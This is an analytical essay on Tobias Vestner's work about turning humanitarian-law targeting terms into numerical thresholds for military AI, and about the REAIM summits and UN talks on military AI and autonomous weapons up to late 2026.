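"Excessive" is harder to quantify, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Vestner describes an existing computer model that assigns numerical weights to both and factors in probabilities. If a simple version of such a model valued the destruction of an ammunition depot at 30 points and each expected civilian death at 5, the attack would become excessive at the seventh expected death. The law supplies neither number, so an official has to choose both, perhaps years before the attack. The calculation makes that choice explicit and consistent, which helps anyone checking it, but the chosen values may still be wrong.

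The same difficulty affects the word "feasible" in the rule of precautions. Vestner suggests that an army might rule out a measure with less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm if it also conflicted sharply with military needs. But a fixed cut-off leaves out how many people the measure could save. It could exclude a warning with a 15 per cent chance of emptying a building of 100 people, which would spare 15 on average, yet keep one with a 50 per cent chance of emptying a building of ten, which would spare an average of five.

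Part of the legal test for some terms might disappear. Under Red Cross guidance, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities depends partly on whether the act is meant to support one side against the other. Software cannot detect intent, so Vestner expects armed forces to infer participation from behaviour, much as the United States has done in "signature strikes" on people whose activities fit a profile. A farmer digging beside a road at night may then look the same as someone planting a bomb. Vestner also expects systems either to ignore the intentions of fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because of wounds or sickness) or to deduce them from what the systems can detect.

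### Prediction and endorsement

Vestner calls this change likely or plausible but does not recommend it, and his 80 and 20 per cent figures are illustrations. He sees a possible benefit, since allies that share their methods might settle on common values and make the law clearer. He also expects the numbers to influence decisions made without AI, because it is simpler for an organisation to use the same definitions throughout.

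The prediction is most convincing for thresholds, because someone has to choose a cut-off for a system that gives probabilities. It is less certain that armed forces will have to define every legal term, because a machine-learning system can learn to recognise surrender from labelled images without a written definition. The people who label the images may disagree about the same vague cases as lawyers do.

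US practice is also evidence against the idea that numbers will spread through the law as a whole. Vestner points out that the US military already uses computer models to estimate how many civilians an attack may kill or injure. Yet under the July 2023 edition of the US Law of War Manual, the test of excessive harm still "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". Commanders receive a number for the expected harm and then decide whether that harm is excessive. AI could improve the estimates without changing this arrangement.

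Vestner acknowledges that states may avoid common threshold values to preserve their freedom of action, which also gives them a reason to keep their own thresholds secret. An army's practice becomes more precise when it sets its own numbers, but if those numbers are secret, other states cannot adopt or challenge them.

### Objections and Vestner's answer

Vestner cites *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, for the view that targeting rules resist quantification and that people must therefore always make the decisions. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary of the report, fully autonomous weapons would be incapable of meeting the standards of IHL. Vestner replies that AI systems cannot work within the law unless someone specifies and quantifies its terms, and that this process has already begun. This shows that armed forces can produce numbers, but not that the numbers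 reflect what the law requires, which was the point of the objection. Vestner could therefore be right about what armed forces will do even if the result falls short of the law, as Human Rights Watch argues.

Human Rights Watch has since put more weight on an argument that does not depend on accuracy. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), it presented a report with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic that found such weapons incompatible with principles including human dignity. In passages quoted by the news site Common Dreams, the report argues that the concern about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

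Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object to autonomous weapons because they make killing systematic. Defenders value these weapons because machines feel no fear or anger, but Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst episodes in history involved systematic, dispassionate killing. According to a summary by Utrecht University's Intimacies of Remote Warfare project, they argue that computerised routines weaken attackers' sense of responsibility and reduce the people they target to objects. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work and warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

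Vestner accepts that a more numerical process may leave less room for emotion, instinct and spontaneity. He argues that this does not in itself make targeting less humane, because armed forces will continue to apply the reasons and measures that protect human dignity. He cites Renic and Schwarz in a footnote but does not answer them in detail. His argument covers protections that programmers can write down, such as a ban on attacking people who raise their hands. Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with the soldier who has permission to fire and decides not to, and Vestner does not explain what would replace that restraint.

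## The summits on responsible military AI

Rules of engagement bind only the force that issues them, so governments have to agree on any limits on military AI that their countries are to share. Since 2022 Vestner has followed one attempt at such an agreement, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). He co-wrote an article around each of the first three summits and a fourth article on the UN talks that grew out of them.

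"Responsible AI" began as a label for ethical guidance on civilian software. The US defence department brought the idea into military policy with a set of principles in February 2020, and NATO adopted its own in 2021.

### Policies that may become law

In November 2022, three months before the first summit, Vestner and Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, introduced the *Responsible AI Symposium*, a series of posts on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. They wrote that the link between responsible AI policies and international law "deserves clarification". Before the series, GCSP had started the Geneva Process on AI Principles, a project on the question, and held an expert workshop.

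Vestner's post identified six points where the principles relate to the law. GCSP's *The Nexus Between Responsible Military AI and International Law* (2023) summarises his view that most of the principles are policies, which states call principles because they serve as guiding criteria. He recommended them as a basis for later law and urged states to refine them.

A government can decide at once, and on its own, that its forces will use targeting software only if operators can understand how it reaches its results. The next government can drop that policy unless it has become international law, which happens only if states write it into a treaty or follow it so consistently, and out of a sense of legal duty, that it becomes customary law.

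### The Hague, 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 2,000 people attended from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, and 80 states joined a closed roundtable. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Fifty-seven states, including the United States and China, backed a Call to Action, agreeing to keep discussing responsible military AI and to share knowledge and good practice. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it because they were wary of building norms outside the UN.

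Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin reviewed the summit a month later in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published by Just Security. They found the Call vague and cautious, but thought it mattered politically that so many states had committed to keep the subject on the international agenda. They also welcomed the summit's scope. Diplomats had until then mostly discussed autonomous weapons, whereas the panels in The Hague also covered nuclear risks, drone swarms and ways to reduce civilian harm.

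Their main doubt was whether the project would spread beyond the West, since most of the session organisers and prominent speakers were Western. They could not tell whether China would stay involved, or whether countries that wanted to ban autonomous weapons would see the summit as a help or a threat. They still expected responsible AI to influence future policy and law.

At the summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its 12 guidelines included legal reviews, safeguards, appropriate human judgement, and oversight by senior officials of high-consequence uses such as weapons. Vestner and François-Blouin considered it more specific and ambitious than the Call. By September 2024, 54 states had signed the Declaration.

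### Seoul, 2024

Vestner wrote his second article, *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*, with Simon Cleobury, a GCSP colleague. Just Security published it shortly before delegates met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. A group of 35 countries, including China, had already agreed on the outcome document, a Blueprint for Action. The organisers hoped that Brazil, India and South Africa would join, and planned to follow up with a Plan for Action in 2025.

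More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint. China had taken part in the advance negotiations but did not endorse it, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The follow-up summit was delayed until February 2026.

Vestner and Cleobury wrote that many still saw REAIM as a mainly Western initiative. Both valued it as the only forum where companies and researchers could discuss the whole range of military AI with governments. They thought that no single process could cover every problem and that ideas from the summits could feed into later UN negotiations.

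Stop Killer Robots, the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thought the summits could distract states from negotiating one. In 2023 it called the new commitments weak. Before the Seoul summit, in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), it objected that neither the Call nor the US declaration asked for negotiations on new law. It pointed to Israel's use in Gaza of a system that suggested people as targets, and argued that the summits were of little use unless states were prepared to decide whether such practices were acceptable.

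Vestner answers only part of this in his articles. He reports the campaign's criticism and accepts that the documents are vague and contain no call for treaty negotiations, but he defends the summits as preparation for binding rules elsewhere. Yet Vestner and Cleobury list Britain and South Korea, two of the five governments hosting the Seoul summit, among the states opposed to any new binding instrument on autonomous weapons. For those two at least, the summits were not a step towards the treaty that campaigners wanted. Vestner also does not judge particular uses of AI in war in these articles, although his proposals on legal reviews and rules of engagement suggest what a responsible force would have to do.

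### The American withdrawal

The third article, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, appeared in Just Security just before ministers met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In it, Vestner and Cleobury called the new US position a "paradigm shift" for the process. The United States had been active in the first two summits but would not help drive the third.

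They drew much of their evidence from official documents. The US defence department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle, called for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism", and set "any lawful use" as the only limit on AI. The new National Defense Strategy dismissed the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. In October 2025 the United States had also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting an earlier one, saying it could lead to a global regime with central control over the technology and American forces. Work on the Political Declaration had stopped when the administration changed.

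A limit of "any lawful use" leaves international humanitarian law in place but removes the further restrictions that responsible AI policies had added, such as holding back a lawful system until its operators understand it better. The reversal also shows the weakness of treating policies as building blocks for law, because a government can withdraw them before any law is based on them.

Vestner and Cleobury thought a "norm cascade", in which other states follow once enough have adopted a standard, had become harder to achieve. They wrote that no major military power was now strongly engaged and that much of the world's AI comes from the United States. The one opportunity they saw for the summits was to take over the practical work that the Political Declaration had left unfinished.

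Support fell in A Coruña, as the endorsements show:

| Summit | Outcome document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 at first, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, reports that fewer than half of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit had endorsed its document three weeks later. The figures fit the claim of a paradigm shift, but the American withdrawal may not be the only cause. RSIS also blamed the long gap since the Seoul summit and worsening relations between the United States and Europe. China had already withheld its support in 2024, when the United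 States was still supportive.

RSIS questioned whether there would be a fourth summit, but on 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, Harjani (2026) took the announcement as a sign that states still wanted the summits, but thought Kenya would have to show what they add to the UN talks. He suggested replacing the usual outcome document with working groups on specific problems, a permanent platform for companies, or more training in each region.

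Vestner and Cleobury had already argued that the summits were worth keeping because industry and researchers can speak there on a more equal footing with governments than in UN meetings. That reason applies however many states sign a document, but it does not explain how the summits could influence the armed forces of countries that stay away or decline to sign.

### A dialogue between summits

Vestner and Cleobury offered two options. The summits could remain an annual occasion to exchange views. More ambitiously, the organisers could create a permanent, year-round dialogue among states, companies, researchers and other groups, without the formality of the UN, and use the annual summits to establish global norms. For example, engineers and military lawyers might spend a year working out how to retest target-recognition software after an update, and ministers could then endorse the result.

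The Dutch foreign ministry had used the first summit to launch a Global Commission on responsible military AI (GC REAIM). The commission's September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, had already made a similar proposal, with a permanent dialogue among its five core recommendations. The states in A Coruña adopted two of the five, on anchoring military AI in law and ethics and on keeping people responsible throughout a system's life. They left out the dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

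According to RSIS, governments hesitate to create new bodies because of the cost of running them. Vestner and Cleobury did not say who would fund or run the dialogue they proposed, or how it would choose its members.

Something close to Vestner and Cleobury's proposal has since appeared inside the UN system. In June 2026 UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, where Vestner was once a fellow, presented a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, described plans to launch a forum there on 22 October for people from "every relevant sector". UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. He said the centre had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, which has therefore not cut itself off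 from every international effort on the subject. Neither account links the forum to Vestner and Cleobury's proposal.

A standing dialogue would also give companies regular access to officials who are still deciding the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that the companies' advice can turn into undue influence over policies and standards. Governments need the companies' technical knowledge but insist on making the decisions themselves. SIPRI argues that this formal control is not enough if officials know too little to judge the advice. For example, a manufacturer might tell them that a test is impossible when it is only expensive, and they would have no way to check.

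Vestner's articles do not deal with this risk. In 2023 he and François-Blouin distinguished between companies that engage openly with ethical problems, such as those behind Europe's Future Combat Air System, and others that sell their products with little apparent concern for them. But even a conscientious firm has an interest in lenient rules. SIPRI's essay came out after all of Vestner's articles, but Stop Killer Robots had already complained before the Seoul summit that it was also an industry event, with an exhibition of military technology. The 2026 proposal for a dialogue includes no safeguards against company influence, such as a requirement to disclose commercial interests.

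### The larger role of the General Assembly

In February 2026, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that the UN General Assembly was playing a greater role in military AI, as they had anticipated before the Seoul summit. In their 2024 article, they wrote that the assembly "may play a greater role", with possible new processes on both autonomous weapons and responsible AI. This prediction was cautious and partly based on existing plans. The summit's hosts had already decided to bring a resolution to the assembly in October 2024, and the article described its likely contents.

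Events followed the forecast closely on responsible AI. The assembly adopted the resolution in 2024 and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others. His report the next year recommended a dedicated process, and a second resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The assembly did much less on autonomous weapons. Austria had put the subject on the assembly's agenda in 2023, but the 2024 and 2025 resolutions led only to short consultations in New York and left the main work to an existing expert group.

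The Geneva talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. States and campaigners attended, and one campaign group, Privacy International, presented recommendations on human rights. The agenda ranged from basic terminology to next steps, but the talks had not yet produced specific points of agreement, according to Harjani.

Vestner and Cleobury discussed the meeting in July in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). They thought it could lead to a single UN forum that would bring the scattered talks together and include every state. According to GCSP's summary of the article, they did not expect this to be easy, because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

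In February they had expected the June talks to lead to an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. SIPRI reports that on 30 October the assembly's disarmament committee instead mandated "structured dialogues" in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States have not yet agreed on what the process should achieve, and will use the dialogues to discuss it. The UN's role has thus continued to grow, but states have so far not committed to negotiating anything.

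### Autonomous weapons after 2026

The older expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS), works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 it produced 11 non-binding principles. France and Germany later supported a "two-tier" approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest. The group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026.

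According to Vestner and Cleobury, there would be no need for a separate process in the General Assembly if the parties told the group to negotiate a binding treaty. If the new mandate fell short of that, there would be strong calls to move the negotiations to the assembly. States would then be unlikely to accept another formal process on military AI in general, so they would have to merge the two subjects or give REAIM lower priority.

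Early on 21 November 2026, the parties settled on a weaker mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), another Associated Press report, quotes Stop Killer Robots' complaint about a "watered-down mandate".

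This is close to Vestner and Cleobury's second scenario. Some observers and former officers already say that states should consider a process without the consensus rule. The General Assembly could adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. A treaty may have enough votes, since Stop Killer Robots counts 163 states as supporters of an assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but supporting a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a treaty would. The United States, Russia and Israel could also refuse to join.

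The wider talks on military AI received their mandate three weeks before the expert group's future was settled, whereas Vestner and Cleobury had expected a treaty process on autonomous weapons to come first and crowd out those talks. The talks and the expert group both now run until 2028. The disarmament committee normally meets in October, so supporters of a treaty will probably have their next chance to propose negotiations there in the autumn of 2027, about six months after the Nairobi summit.
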